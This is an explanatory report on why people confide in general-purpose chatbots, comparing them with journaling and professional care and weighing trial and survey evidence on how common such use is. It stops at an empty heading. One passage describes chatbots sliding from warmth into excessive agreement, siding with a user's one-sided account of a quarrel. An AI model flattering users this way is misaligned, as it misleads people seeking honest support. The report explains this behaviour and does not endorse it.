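# Why people turn to general-purpose chatbots for emotional support, and how that compares with journaling

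## Chatbots, journals and professional care

General-purpose chatbots are conversational AI systems built for a wide range of tasks. The best known are ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Their makers did not design them as a mental-health service, but many people write to them about quarrels, grief and worries that they once kept to themselves, wrote in a diary or took to a friend. Psychologists have run experiments on writing about feelings since 1986, but research on the effects of a general-purpose chatbot's replies is only a few years old.

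A woman might be awake at one in the morning after a quarrel with her sister, who accused her of leaving their mother's care to everyone else. She could write in a notebook, type to a chatbot, message a friend who may be asleep, or book an appointment with a therapist for a later week. People tend to describe all four as "getting it off your chest" or "getting help", but there are some large differences between them.

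Suppose she writes in the notebook, "I think she's right about me." This is disclosure, which means putting a private thought or feeling into words, on paper or to a listener. She has not yet received emotional support, which here means comfort, understanding or advice about her feelings from a person or a chatbot, without any claim to treat an illness. Her friend could give support without any disclosure, by noticing the next morning how tired she looks and putting an arm round her. A kind message that misses her meaning is still support, though it may do nothing for her. *Linguistic Synchrony Predicts the Immediate and Lasting Impact of Text-Based Emotional Support* draws on more than a million online support exchanges, in which attempts at support worked better when the language of helper and recipient matched.

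Relief is feeling better shortly after disclosure, even if neither the problem nor her view of it has changed. If she shuts the notebook, feels lighter and falls asleep, she has had relief. Emotional processing is a slower, lasting change in how she understands and feels about the quarrel, so that it troubles her less when it comes back to mind. She can check for it when her sister next phones. In *Emotional Processing Therapy*, a chapter for people with post-traumatic stress, Baker (2010) compares an unprocessed memory to a jigsaw with its pieces mixed up, which the person gradually puts together by talking. She could equally process the quarrel alone on a walk, without telling anyone.

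Experiments suggest that talking about an upsetting experience can bring relief without helping people process it. Zech and Rimé (2005), in *Is talking about an emotional experience helpful?*, assigned some participants to talk about an upsetting episode and others to describe only the facts, talk about something else or not talk. Those who talked about their emotions reported more benefit from the session than the control participants did. But in follow-ups up to two months later, the episode had lost no more of its emotional impact for them than for the others.

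A later experiment suggests what was missing. Nils and Rimé (2012), in *Beyond the Myth of Venting*, showed 89 people a distressing film and then had each of them talk about it for five to ten minutes with a friend, partner or sibling. The researchers had privately told these listeners to respond with sympathy, a more hopeful interpretation of the film, both or neither. When the participants watched the film again two days later, those whose listener had offered the new interpretation rated its emotional impact at 5.70 on a ten-point scale, against 7.08 for the rest. Sympathy made no difference to that rating. Straight after the conversation, it left people feeling closer to the listener and less lonely, but slightly more upset by the film (7.01 against 6.23). Watching strangers suffer on film differs from quarrelling with one's own sister, and the researchers scripted the listeners' consolations,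 so I would not assume that every reinterpretation works as well.

The review *Integrating emotion regulation and emotional intelligence traditions* reaches a compatible conclusion, that sharing an emotion does not by itself bring recovery but helps people indirectly by strengthening their bonds with others. Messaging the friend may therefore be worthwhile even if the quarrel hurts just as much the next day.

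The therapist's appointment is professional care, meaning assessment and treatment by a trained and accountable clinician, including psychotherapy, medication and crisis services. It is the only one of her four options that comes with formal duties. The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) states that licensed providers follow a code of ethics, answer to state licensing boards and must report potential harm to the patient or to others. Care may not bring immediate relief, as when a psychiatrist spends the appointment adjusting a dose. Not every bad night calls for professional care. If she is upset after a quarrel but sleeping normally by the weekend, she probably never needed the appointment. If she has barely slept for a month and is thinking about dying, she needs a clinician, even if she has a good friend to talk to.

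### Three kinds of chatbot

Someone who confides in a chatbot is most likely using a general-purpose one, and may not have opened it to talk about their feelings. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a person who asks for help with an apology after a fight and reveals guilt while explaining what the apology is for. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) also notes that people can start to disclose their feelings in a familiar tool, without separately searching for a mental-health service.

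Companion apps, such as Replika and Character.ai, offer a simulated relationship. Users can typically give the companion a gender, an age and a life story, and some apps add a voice or video calls. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) reports that the number of active companion apps grew from 16 in 2022 to 337 by July 2025. Companions often use the same underlying technology as assistants, so *A Life of Its Own* (2026) defines a companion by its relational purpose and the settings that support it.

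Developers design and test purpose-built mental-health chatbots to deliver psychological exercises or treatment. Most early ones followed scripts or decision trees, according to *A Conditional Companion* (2026), matching users' answers to prewritten replies. Woebot and Wysa offered short exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to examine and change the thoughts and habits that contribute to their distress. Newer systems such as Dartmouth College's Therabot generate their own sentences, much as ChatGPT does.

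*Digital Companionship* (2025) describes people using assistants as companions and asking companions for practical advice. The American Psychological Association puts Character.ai in the same category as ChatGPT because neither claims to address mental health. A chatbot's intended purpose still matters, because it affects which evidence applies. Specialists trained and tested Therabot for patients, so a good result for it does not carry over to whatever chatbot someone has on their phone.

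### Why a chatbot's reply sounds warm

A general-purpose chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words). Given the conversation so far, the model computes a probability for each token that could come next. The system picks one, usually one of the more likely ones, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. If a user types that she has had a horrible fight with her sister, "I'm" may be a likely first token and "sorry" a likely second. Many current models also generate working notes in the same way before the visible reply.

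The probabilities come from training. Developers first adjust the model's billions of internal numbers until it predicts a vast body of human writing well. That writing contains a great deal of consolation, in letters, advice columns and forum replies. The developers then train the model further on sample conversations and on ratings, for which people or other AI systems compare possible replies and mark the better one. Each round makes the favoured sort of reply more probable. Raters tend to like courtesy and attention to feelings, so training makes a warm opening the usual one, whether or not the system feels sorry for her.

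Warmth can turn into excessive agreement, where a chatbot endorses what the user says when it should question it. The chatbot might go beyond "That sounds painful" and say "Your sister was being unfair," though it has heard only one side of the quarrel. Shi and colleagues attribute this tendency to business incentives, since companies gain from longer conversations and return visits. That may well be part of the cause, but training on ratings from people who enjoy agreement could produce much of it without any such motive.

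### Journals and the expressive-writing protocol

Journaling means writing for oneself about one's experiences and feelings, in any form and for any length of time. Baker observes that, unlike in live conversation, nobody is there to give the diarist feedback, support or insight. He concludes that writing is more a personal exploration of feeling than "a medium for change".

Expressive writing, which is narrower than journaling, is a research protocol in which people write about an upsetting experience for a set time, usually 15 to 20 minutes on several days. A comparison group writes for just as long about something superficial. The blog post *Expressing Negative Experience is Both Symptom and Cure* (2007) counted more than 150 studies since the first in 1986. Those studies are the main test of Baker's view that writing changes little.

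Some papers use the term "expressive writing" loosely. *Toxic Relationships Described by People With Breast Cancer on Reddit* classes venting on a public forum as a form of expressive writing and cites the research on expressive writing in its favour. That research may not apply to forum posts, because they have readers who may answer, and the people posting choose when to write, what to write about and how much. The same caution applies to the woman's notebook. She might write for two minutes or two hours, and she might write the same angry page every night, which participants in expressive-writing experiments were not asked to do.

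### How to read the evidence

Suppose a woman who has quarrelled with her sister types to a chatbot every night for three weeks and then feels better. The chatbot may have helped, but her sister may have apologised, or the quarrel may have faded, as most do. A randomized trial addresses this by randomly assigning people either to use the chatbot or to join a control group, which goes without it or gets something else. With enough people, apologies and fading quarrels should be about equally common in both groups, so researchers can attribute a difference at the end to the chatbot.

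Whether a chatbot appears to help can depend on the control group. In *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms*, anxiety fell among people who received therapy from either an AI system or peer counsellors, but in the main analysis neither group did significantly better than people who received nothing. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* tested the Wysa app by giving it to some patients waiting for talking therapy in London. Their depression scores changed by 2.62 points on average, compared with 2.59 points for patients without it. The trial was too small to settle much, with 76 patients, 30 of whom dropped out of contact, but without the comparison group, readers could have attributed the whole change to the app.

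The control group in a trial is often a waiting list, whose members get the treatment after the trial ends. One trial of the mental-health chatbot Kai, *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, randomly assigned 995 distressed students to twelve weeks with the chatbot, to face-to-face group therapy or to a waiting list. Comparing the chatbot with group therapy is a much harder test than comparing it with waiting. Who runs a trial also matters. Anat Shoshani, who presented the Kai findings in an interview with HCPLive, is chief psychologist at the company that makes the chatbot.

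Most of these trials measure symptoms by self-report, usually with a questionnaire. On the PHQ-9, a common questionnaire for depression, people rate how often they have had each of nine symptoms in the past two weeks, giving a total from 0 to 27. People can report their own sadness more directly than anyone else can, but those who know they got the chatbot may report milder symptoms because they expect to improve.

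Studies without random assignment can usually show only a correlation, meaning that two things tend to occur together. Shi and colleagues note, for example, that lonely people are overrepresented among those who turn to AI for emotional support. This correlation alone doesn't establish whether loneliness leads people to use chatbots, chatbot use makes them lonelier, or something else, such as a move to a new city, causes both.

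Trials report the difference between two groups as an effect size, d, which is the gap between their average scores measured in standard deviations. The standard deviation describes how widely individual scores spread around the average. For example, if a chatbot group ends with an average PHQ-9 score of 8, a control group ends with 10, and the standard deviation is 5, then d is (8 − 10) / 5 = −0.4. The minus sign means fewer symptoms in the chatbot group. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of −0.4 means that a randomly chosen chatbot user would have a lower score than a randomly chosen control about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

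*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 147 adults. One group used a therapy chatbot, another talked to ChatGPT three times a week about whatever was bothering them, and a third did neither. Compared with the third group, the effect on PHQ-9 depression scores was d = −0.47 for the therapy chatbot and −0.44 for ChatGPT, and chance alone would rarely produce differences that large. On a second depression questionnaire, the effects were only −0.25 and −0.12, which could easily be due to chance. All the participants knew which group they were in, and the trial excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment. The ChatGPT result is encouraging for a 2024 model that nobody had adapted for therapy, but it is a comparison with doing nothing, and no group spent the same time writing in a notebook.

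## How many people use chatbots for psychological support

Published figures range from about 2% to 63%, mostly because they measure different things. The lowest are shares of conversations and come from chatbot companies' records. The rest come from surveys and are shares of people, ranging from 12% to 63%.

### Why the surveys disagree

Surveys of AI users will give higher figures than surveys of everyone. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) describes a study by Dorit Hadar Shoval and colleagues, in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with their mental health. *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that 49% of American adults use AI, based on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults. If Shoval's finding held in the United States, about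 16% of all American adults would have used AI this way (0.49 × 0.33).

Even polling firms sometimes confuse the share of AI users with the share of the whole population. Ipsos BVA's *L'impact des usages de l'IA sur la santé mentale des jeunes européens* (2026) states in a slide headline that nearly a third of young French people talk to AI about their personal lives at least once a week. But the figure on the slide is 33% of the 859 respondents who use AI, which is 28% of all 1,000 surveyed. The error is small here because 86% of the group uses AI, but it would double the figure for American adults.

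Estimates also depend on whether they count any use or only regular use. McBain, Stein and colleagues (2025) ran the first nationally representative US survey on the subject among people aged 12 to 21, for the research institute RAND. They found that 13.1% had at some point used AI tools for help when feeling sad, angry or nervous, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *13% of youths turn to AI for mental health advice*. HealthDay's *13 Percent of U.S. Teens, Young Adults Use Generative AI* (2025) adds that 65.5% of those users sought such advice at least monthly, which works out at 8.6% of all respondents. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that a third of British adults had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily.

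The figure probably depends most on how the survey question is worded. Suppose the woman who quarrelled with her sister asks ChatGPT how to word an apology. Ipsos BVA would count her if she were under 26, because it asked young people about advice on problems with family and friends. RAND would count her only if she thought of the request as help with feeling sad, angry or nervous. If she asked it about the signs of depression because she was worried about her sister, RAND would probably not count her, but the insurer AXA would, because its survey includes advice on helping other people. The AI Security Institute's wording also covers people who chat with an AI for company, even if they aren't distressed.

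Surveys also produce high totals when they list many uses and count anyone who ticks at least one. Ipsos BVA reported that 48% of people aged 11 to 25 in France use AI to talk about intimate and personal matters. That figure appears to include everyone who said yes to any of four uses: advice when stressed (35%), problems with people close to them (33%), feeling sad, angry or low (32%), and handling conflicts (26%).

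AXA's *Mind Health Report* (2026) shows how question wording affects estimates of use, because the same respondents answered two questions about using AI for mental health. One question listed things people might do to look after their own mental health, and 50% of respondents across 18 countries said they regularly or occasionally used "AI-driven tools such as ChatGPT". The other listed eight uses of AI for mental health, and 63% reported at least one. The two figures were 36% and 48% in the United States, and 33% and 46% in the United Kingdom.

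Some survey questions count people who say they would use AI as well as those who already do. IÉSEG's *Baromètre de la Santé Mentale des étudiants* (2025), a survey of 2,000 French students, found that 58% turn to AI for help "or would turn" to it. The figure for psychologists was 60%, but it also includes students who only say they would turn to one, so it doesn't show that 60% of French students see a psychologist.

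Recruitment is harder to judge from the outside. Pew builds its panel by writing to randomly chosen home addresses, so almost every American adult has some chance of being invited. Ipsos drew its samples for AXA and for the European youth survey from its online access panel, whose members signed up to answer questionnaires. It set quotas to match each country's population on traits such as age, gender and region, but quotas can't correct for every difference. People who answer online questionnaires in their spare time are probably more comfortable with new technology than other people their age. Some also tick boxes carelessly, and they are more likely to tick at least one use when the list has eight.

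According to Open Minds' *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress*, 53.6% of 507 American adults surveyed for George Mason University in early December 2025 said they use chatbots to help manage stress, anxiety or other mental-health needs, and about 15% said they do so every day. But the Pew survey, with ten times as many people, found that only 49% of adults use chatbots for any purpose. The George Mason survey's margin of error is about 4.4 percentage points, so even the bottom of its range would mean that every chatbot user in the country uses one for mental health. It's much more likely that the sample contained too many chatbot users. AXA's American figure of 48% has the same problem, which is a reason to distrust both as estimates for the whole population, although they may describe heavy internet users quite well.

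### The main surveys compared

RAND repeated its survey in November 2025 with 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 (RAND, *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots*, 2026). The share seeking advice from chatbots had risen to 19.2% (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, *JAMA Pediatrics*, 2026). Pew's survey of American teenagers in autumn 2025 found that 12% had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice.

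| Survey | When | Who answered | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Autumn 2025 | US, ages 13–17 | Emotional support or advice | 12% |
| McBain and colleagues, first RAND survey | Published November 2025 | US, ages 12–21; 1,058 people | Help when sad, angry or nervous, ever | 13.1% |
| McBain and colleagues, second RAND survey | November 2025 | US, ages 12–21; 1,009 people | Advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% |
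| Shoval and colleagues, in Gawel | Reported November 2026 | Adults who use generative AI | Emotional support, coping advice or other mental-health help | Nearly a third of users |
| UK AI Security Institute | 2025 | UK adults; about 2,000 people | Emotional support or social interaction, past year | 33% |
| Ipsos BVA | January 2026 | Ages 11–25; 1,000 people each in France, Germany and Sweden, 800 in Ireland | Intimate and personal matters | France 48%, Sweden 54%, Ireland 62%, Germany 63% |
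| George Mason University, in Open Minds | December 2025 | US adults; 507 people | Managing stress, anxiety or other mental-health needs | 53.6% |
| AXA | January–February 2026 | 18 countries, ages 18–75; 19,000 people | Any of eight mental-health uses | 63% (US 48%, UK 46%) |

Pew's 12% and RAND's 19.2% come from surveys done in the same country in the same autumn. Age probably explains much of the gap, since RAND surveyed people up to 21 and Pew only up to 17. In RAND's first survey, 22.2% of those aged 18 to 21 had sought advice from AI, compared with 13.1% of the whole sample.

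The two RAND surveys are the best evidence in the table that such use is growing. The Washington Times (2026) reports an increase of more than 40%, with about 8.2 million young Americans now seeking this advice. With samples of this size, chance would rarely produce a six-point gap. However, RAND first asked about feeling sad, angry or nervous, and the second survey added "stressed", according to The Washington Times. This change could explain some of the rise, because far more students would call themselves stressed in exam week than sad or angry. It probably doesn't explain all of it, given how quickly young people have taken up chatbots for other purposes.

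CNIL's *Les jeunes européens & l'IA conversationnelle* (2026) lists the European youth survey's two sponsors as CNIL itself, the French data-protection authority, and Groupe VYV, a group of French mutual health insurers. Both have a professional interest in the subject. The large differences between countries are puzzling, because the survey firm asked young people in all four the same questions. Unless the translations differ in tone, wording can't explain why the figure was 63% in Germany and 48% in France. Part of the 15-point gap may reflect how many young people use AI at all, but those shares were too close to explain all of it, at 92% in Germany and 86% in France.

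### Where the figure of over 60% comes from

*More than 60% people use AI for mental health support*, a June 2026 Euronews article by Iraola Iribarren, draws on a survey by the polling firm Ipsos, which AXA commissioned for its yearly report on mental health. Ipsos interviewed 19,000 people online between 12 January and 16 February 2026, including 2,000 in Germany and 1,000 in each of the other countries.

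Ipsos asked people "in what ways" they "engage with artificial intelligence (AI) platforms for mental health purposes or conversations". The phrasing takes for granted that they do so in some way. People then answered for eight uses:

- searching for information to manage their own mental health
- seeking advice on how to help others with theirs
- getting guidance on how to express their mental-health concerns
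- talking regularly to AI as a "virtual confidant" about day-to-day difficulties
- working out what to do to manage their mental health
- receiving an assessment of their current mental health
- finding a suitable professional or clinic
- tracking their moods

The 63% includes anyone who did at least one of these, even occasionally. Only using AI as a virtual confidant clearly counts as emotional support. Looking up a clinic's address is more like using a search engine. In the slides for Switzerland, 55% of people reported at least one use, but only 27% used AI as a confidant. If the proportion were similar elsewhere, roughly 31% of all respondents would confide in AI. This is a rough guess, since Switzerland may not be typical.

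The 63% is an average of 18 countries' results. AXA did not weight it by population, so it isn't the share of people across those countries, and a note in the slides warns readers not to treat it as a "world" result. China (88%), the Philippines (86%), Turkey (83%) and Thailand (82%) raise the average, which is 57% for the other 14 countries. Euronews reported the figure as "more than six in 10 people" without this warning. Its article also describes the 63% as the share using "AI-driven tools such as ChatGPT", which is close to the wording of the question that produced the 50% figure.

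AXA's *Mental health* (2026), the press release for the survey, gives the figure as 61% rather than 63%. Ipsos asked 7,977 "users of AI platforms for mental health purposes or conversations" follow-up questions, such as whether they were satisfied with the advice. They made up 42% of the sample, which suggests that Ipsos didn't treat everyone in the 63% as a user.

AXA has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells health insurance. The full report by AXA (2026) recommends the company's own Mind Health Self Check and online manager training to employers. In Britain, AXA (2026) accompanied the national results with a reminder that its members get fast access to mental-health support. AXA benefits if readers think that mental health is getting worse and that people are making do with unsuitable substitutes. This may help explain why the headline figure is the 63% who have used AI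 for anything on the list, rather than the 21% who use it regularly, though it gives no reason to think Ipsos falsified anything.

### Surveys and chat logs

Companies that run chatbots can count conversations directly. OpenAI reported in 2025 that 1.9% of messages to ChatGPT concerned relationships or personal reflection. In the same year Anthropic classed 2.9% of conversations with Claude as affective, a category that covered relationship advice, coaching, counselling and companionship. Both companies used software to classify the text. The share of conversations can be much lower than the share of people who seek support, so these results do not show that the surveys exaggerate, although some commentators took them as proof.

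Suppose 100 users each have 50 conversations a month, and 25 of the users talk about their feelings in 6 of their 50. Those 25 users have 150 such conversations, which is 3% of the 5,000 total. A survey would find that 25% of the users seek emotional support, while an analysis of the logs would find that 3% of conversations involve it.

The general relationship is

share of conversations = p × f × r

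where p is the share of users who ever have such conversations, f is the share of those people's conversations that are emotional, and r is how many conversations they have compared with the average user. In the example r is 1, so the sum is 0.25 × 0.12 = 0.03. If the 25 people had twice as many conversations as average, r would be 2, and only 6% of their conversations would need to be emotional to give the same total. With Shoval's third of users and Anthropic's 2.9%, f comes out at about 9%, or one conversation in eleven. That mixes two different groups of users, so it only shows that the numbers are compatible.

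The formula also shows why nobody can work out the number of people from the share of conversations alone. The total would be 3% if 3% of every user's conversations were emotional, but also if 3% of users talked about nothing else and the other 97% never mentioned their feelings. The second possibility would be far more worrying, and the company would need to count by user to tell the two apart.

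Log analyses may also miss conversations that users would describe as support. Shi and colleagues describe a case in which somebody asks for help with an apology and ends up explaining how guilty she feels. Software might reasonably classify that exchange as writing help, while she might well report in a survey that she had gone to ChatGPT for advice about her family. The software may also classify a question about a colleague's bad mood as emotional when the person who typed it considers it a work matter. OpenAI counted messages, whereas Anthropic counted conversations, so their percentages are not strictly comparable.

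In mid-2025 people were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day, so even 1.9% of them is nearly 50 million a day. Both companies' analyses now describe an earlier stage of use, and they exclude under-18s, whom RAND, Pew and Ipsos BVA have studied most closely.

Which figure to use therefore depends on the question. For the share of young Americans who have ever asked a chatbot for advice when they felt bad, RAND's 19% is the best available figure, though Pew's 12% is better for those still at school. For the share of a chatbot's traffic that is emotional, the right figure is the 2 to 3% from the logs. The AXA figure is much broader, covering adults on online panels who have used AI for anything to do with mental health, their own or somebody else's. There is less evidence on how many American adults use chatbots for emotional support. Applying Shoval's finding to Pew's count of chatbot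 users gives about 16%. *Current Real-World Use of Large Language Models for Mental Health*, which used a sample stratified by age, sex and race, found 24%. The true figure is plausibly between a sixth and a quarter.

### Who does it most

Young adults use chatbots for support more than older people or younger teenagers do. Gotkine (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Often Used by Teens for Mental Health Advice* that use in RAND's second survey was more common at ages 18 to 21 than at 12 to 14. In France, Ipsos BVA found that 35% of children aged 11 and 12 talked to AI about personal matters, rising to 61% at ages 23 to 25. Among Swiss adults in the AXA survey, 46% of those aged 18 to 24 used AI as a confidant, compared with 14% of those aged 55 and over. The youngest Swiss group had only 94 people, but the gap is far too wide to be due to chance.

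People in distress are also more likely to turn to chatbots for support. Ipsos BVA gave its respondents the GAD-7, a seven-question anxiety scale scored from 0 to 21, on which 10 or more suggests an anxiety disorder. Of the young French people who scored 10 or more, 68% used AI for personal matters, compared with 48% of the whole sample. They made up 28% of the sample, which implies a rate of about 40% among everyone else. Among adult AI users, Shoval and colleagues found that almost half of those in severe psychological distress turned to AI for help, compared with nearly a third overall.

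Age may explain some of the French difference. The share scoring 10 or more rises from 13% of 11- and 12-year-olds to 45% of those aged 23 to 25, and the use of AI for personal matters also rises with age. A fair comparison would be between anxious and calm people of the same age. Age is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because use is highest in the oldest French group, at 61%, and that is still below the 68% for anxious people of all ages.

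AI use may not rise steadily as mental health worsens. AXA sorts people into four levels of mental health, from "flourishing" down to "struggling". In Switzerland, 32% of flourishing people had used AI for at least one of the eight purposes, compared with 74% of those on the second-lowest level, "languishing", and 65% of those who were struggling. The struggling group had only 108 people, so the dip could be due to chance. Or some people who feel very bad may stop looking for help of any kind, in which case surveys of users would miss some of those who need help most.

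There is no consistent difference between the sexes. In RAND's second survey, girls and young women sought advice more often than boys and young men. Among young French people, the figures were 47% for girls and 49% for boys. Compared with non-users, the 24% of American adults who used language models for their mental health were more likely to be male and more likely to be Black, and had poorer mental health and quality of life.

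### Whether Americans think it helps

More Americans think chatbots hurt people who use them for loneliness, depression or stress than think they help, according to a June 2026 Pew survey of 3,488 adults (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*). Pew asked respondents about people in general who use chatbots this way, whether or not the respondents had ever done so themselves.

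| Reason for using a chatbot | Mostly helps | Mostly hurts | Unsure | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress | 22% | 29% | 31% | 18% |
| Depression | 17% | 36% | 33% | 14% |
| Loneliness | 19% | 39% | 27% | 14% |

No answer had a majority, and roughly three in ten people didn't know. People aged 65 and over were the most uncertain, with 46% unsure about depression.

Adults under 30 are the most likely to use chatbots for emotional support and also the most likely to think that doing so hurts lonely people. Of these adults, 49% said chatbots do more to hurt lonely people, and 23% said they do more to help. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026) also found young adults the most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for themselves. But they were almost evenly split on stress, at 32% to 30%. They may see asking ChatGPT how to get through a bad week as different from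 relying on it for company.

Asian adults were the only racial or ethnic group Pew examined in which more people saw help for loneliness (37%) than harm (25%), though Pew interviewed them only in English. Among White adults, 43% saw harm and 16% saw help. Kikuchi and colleagues found little or no difference by gender, education or income.

People report milder effects when asked about their own experience. Verasight's *For many users, AI chatbots don't affect loneliness* (2026) reports a survey of 496 Americans in May 2026. Of these, 40% had never interacted with a chatbot, 45% said chatbots had made no difference to how lonely they felt, 10% said they felt less lonely and 5% said they felt lonelier. Among those who had used one, about 17% felt less lonely and 8% lonelier. Most of these users had presumably opened a chatbot for work or homework and had no reason to expect it to affect their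 loneliness. Pew, by contrast, asked about people who go to a chatbot because they are lonely, and many respondents may have been thinking of the suicides and lawsuits they had seen in the news.

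## Why people take their feelings to a chatbot

After a quarrel with her sister, a woman might type to a chatbot at one in the morning because her friends are asleep and she can't afford a therapist. She might have a friend who would gladly pick up the phone, but not want to worry him or hear what he thinks of her. Or she may have opened ChatGPT for help wording an apology and ended up explaining how guilty she feels.

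Three explanations for why people take their feelings to a chatbot are lack of access, social consequences and drift. Lack of access means that help is too expensive, too slow or unavailable when someone wants it. Social consequences are what a person expects to follow from telling someone else, such as worrying them, being judged, owing them something in return or being admitted to hospital. Drift happens when a practical question turns emotional without the person having decided to look for support.

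The difference matters to anyone who wants to help, because a free therapist with an appointment tomorrow would help someone who can't get care but would do little for someone who keeps quiet because she doesn't want to frighten her mother.

### Price, waiting time and the hour of the day

About one in five people who used AI for health information said the cost or difficulty of getting care was a major reason, according to a 2026 poll by KFF, an American health-policy organisation. The share was higher among young and low-income people. Most users said they wanted quick advice. The poll covered health in general, so these answers apply to physical as well as mental health.

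Even people who can afford a therapist may need support when theirs is unavailable, such as late at night. Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, asked 53 American adults who had turned to an AI system during a mental-health crisis to describe the experience in their own words. About 32% said they couldn't reach a professional or a friend at the time, including some who had a regular therapist.

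Still, lack of access can't be the whole explanation even here. Americans in crisis can call or text the 988 helpline for free at any hour, yet more than half of respondents had never tried a helpline. One of them wrote that using ChatGPT "took the least amount of effort".

### The social cost of telling someone

In the same study, 33% of respondents said they feared other people's judgment and 26% feared being a burden. With only 53 respondents, the gap between the 32% who cited access and the 33% who feared judgment is less than one person, so these results don't show whether access or these social fears matter more.

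Varadarajan and colleagues studied people's reasons more systematically. They used software to pick out about 2,000 posts that seemed to mention both AI and severe distress, from 3.3 million posts in 33 Reddit communities, and drew up a list of reasons and experiences from 230 of them. They then turned this list into a questionnaire for 202 American adults who had used AI for emotional support in the past year and had recent mental-health concerns, such as symptoms of a diagnosed condition, self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Of these adults, 71.3% were already seeing a therapist or taking psychiatric medication, and only 15.3% had received no professional care that year.

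Participants could tick as many reasons as they liked. These are the shares for seven of the options:

| Reason for using AI | Share | Researchers' category |
|---|---|---|
| Did not want to burden or worry another person | 62.4% | Interpersonal |
| Worried about judgment or misunderstanding | 53.0% | Interpersonal |
| Had no one they trusted to talk to | 40.1% | Interpersonal |
| Could not afford professional support | 30.7% | Access |
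| Could not get professional support soon enough | 29.2% | Access |
| Did not think the concern was serious enough for professional help | 27.7% | None |
| Feared what might happen if they told a professional | 21.3% | Distrust or fear of the care system |

When the researchers asked participants for their most important reason, 49.0% gave an interpersonal one, 18.8% cited access and 5.9% cited distrust or fear of the care system.

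The 49.0% probably overstates the importance of the social drawbacks of confiding in someone. The list offered four interpersonal reasons and two about access, which gave people more chances to pick an interpersonal one. Dividing by the number of options gives about 12% for each interpersonal reason and 9% for each access reason, a much smaller gap. The fourth interpersonal option, that no one they trusted was available at that moment, could also be about access, for example if everyone was asleep.

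But the number of options can't explain why twice as many people ticked "burden" as ticked either access reason. Burden was the most important reason for 17.8% of participants, almost as many as for both access reasons combined. The sample might explain the gap better. People who already have a therapist or a prescription have mostly got past price and waiting lists, so access could easily come first in a survey of people without care. The researchers also recruited from an online panel and selected for recent mental-health problems, so the percentages don't describe chatbot users in general.

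Not wanting to burden people is different from having nobody to talk to. In the sample, 62.4% gave the first reason and 40.1% gave the second, so at least 22% chose the first without the second. One participant, who was in therapy, used AI to get through panic attacks because they did not want to burden others.

Some people expect to owe something in return for emotional support. Another participant thought that people would want them to be useful in exchange. Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026), in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, found a similar theme in Reddit discussions, where users valued being able to confide without the obligations that come with confiding in a friend. If the woman cries to her friend about her sister tonight, he may reasonably expect her to listen when his marriage is in trouble.

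Other people worry about what a listener might do. One participant in Varadarajan and colleagues' survey was caring for a husband with Alzheimer's disease and feared that nobody would look after him if a professional had the participant admitted to hospital. Cheaper therapy wouldn't remove that fear, but an offer of someone to stay with the husband might.

People may well overestimate some of the downsides of confiding in someone. Varadarajan and colleagues cite experiments by Xuan Zhao and Nicholas Epley in which people who needed help underestimated how willing others would be to give it and overestimated how inconvenienced they would feel. Those experiments did not involve mental-health crises, and a friend who is glad to help once may be less willing the tenth time in a month. The fear of confiding is also justified when the relationship is unsafe.

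### Choosing between an AI and a stranger

People don't always know why they do things, and a list of reasons to tick may suggest ones they hadn't thought of. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) instead measured what people believed about confiding in an AI or a human stranger, then looked at which beliefs predicted whom they chose. Their paper, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, reports three studies with 1,951 participants.

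Participants first described a strong emotional experience from the past month, good or bad. They rated 14 statements, such as "I will feel understood", once for an AI and once for a human, and said which they would rather talk to. In Study 1 they chose before rating. The researchers reversed the order in Studies 2 and 3 so that people couldn't adjust their ratings to justify a choice already made.

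The AI was the more popular choice in Study 1 (75.5%), Study 2 (69.6%) and Study 3 (63.2%). The table shows which partner got the better average rating, and by how many points on a seven-point scale.

| Belief | All participants | Those who chose the AI | Those who chose the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives emotional support | Human by 0.79 | Human by 0.10 | Human by 2.24 |
| Does not judge | AI by 1.32 | AI by 1.93 | No clear difference |
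| Gives good advice | No clear difference | AI by 0.63 | Human by 1.26 |
| Keeps things confidential | AI by 0.39 | AI by 1.04 | Human by 0.97 |

People who chose the AI thought it was nearly as good as a person at comforting them and much less likely to judge them. Those who chose the human expected far more comfort from a person and thought the two were equally likely to judge them.

The researchers then estimated how well each belief predicted the choice of a human when the other three stayed the same. For each one-unit increase in the human's advantage on emotional support, the odds of choosing the human were 3.25 times as high. The corresponding odds ratios were 2.25 for not judging, 1.40 for advice and 1.36 for confidentiality. Someone equally likely to choose either partner would have a 76% chance of choosing the human if the human's advantage on emotional support grew by one unit,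 or a 69% chance if the advantage on not judging grew by the same amount.

Fear of judgment therefore seems to be only part of the reason, since people also go where they expect to find comfort. Concern about burdening others was the most common reason in Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, but these studies didn't measure how much it matters. None of their 14 statements mentioned worrying the listener or owing them anything.

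#### What happened in the conversations

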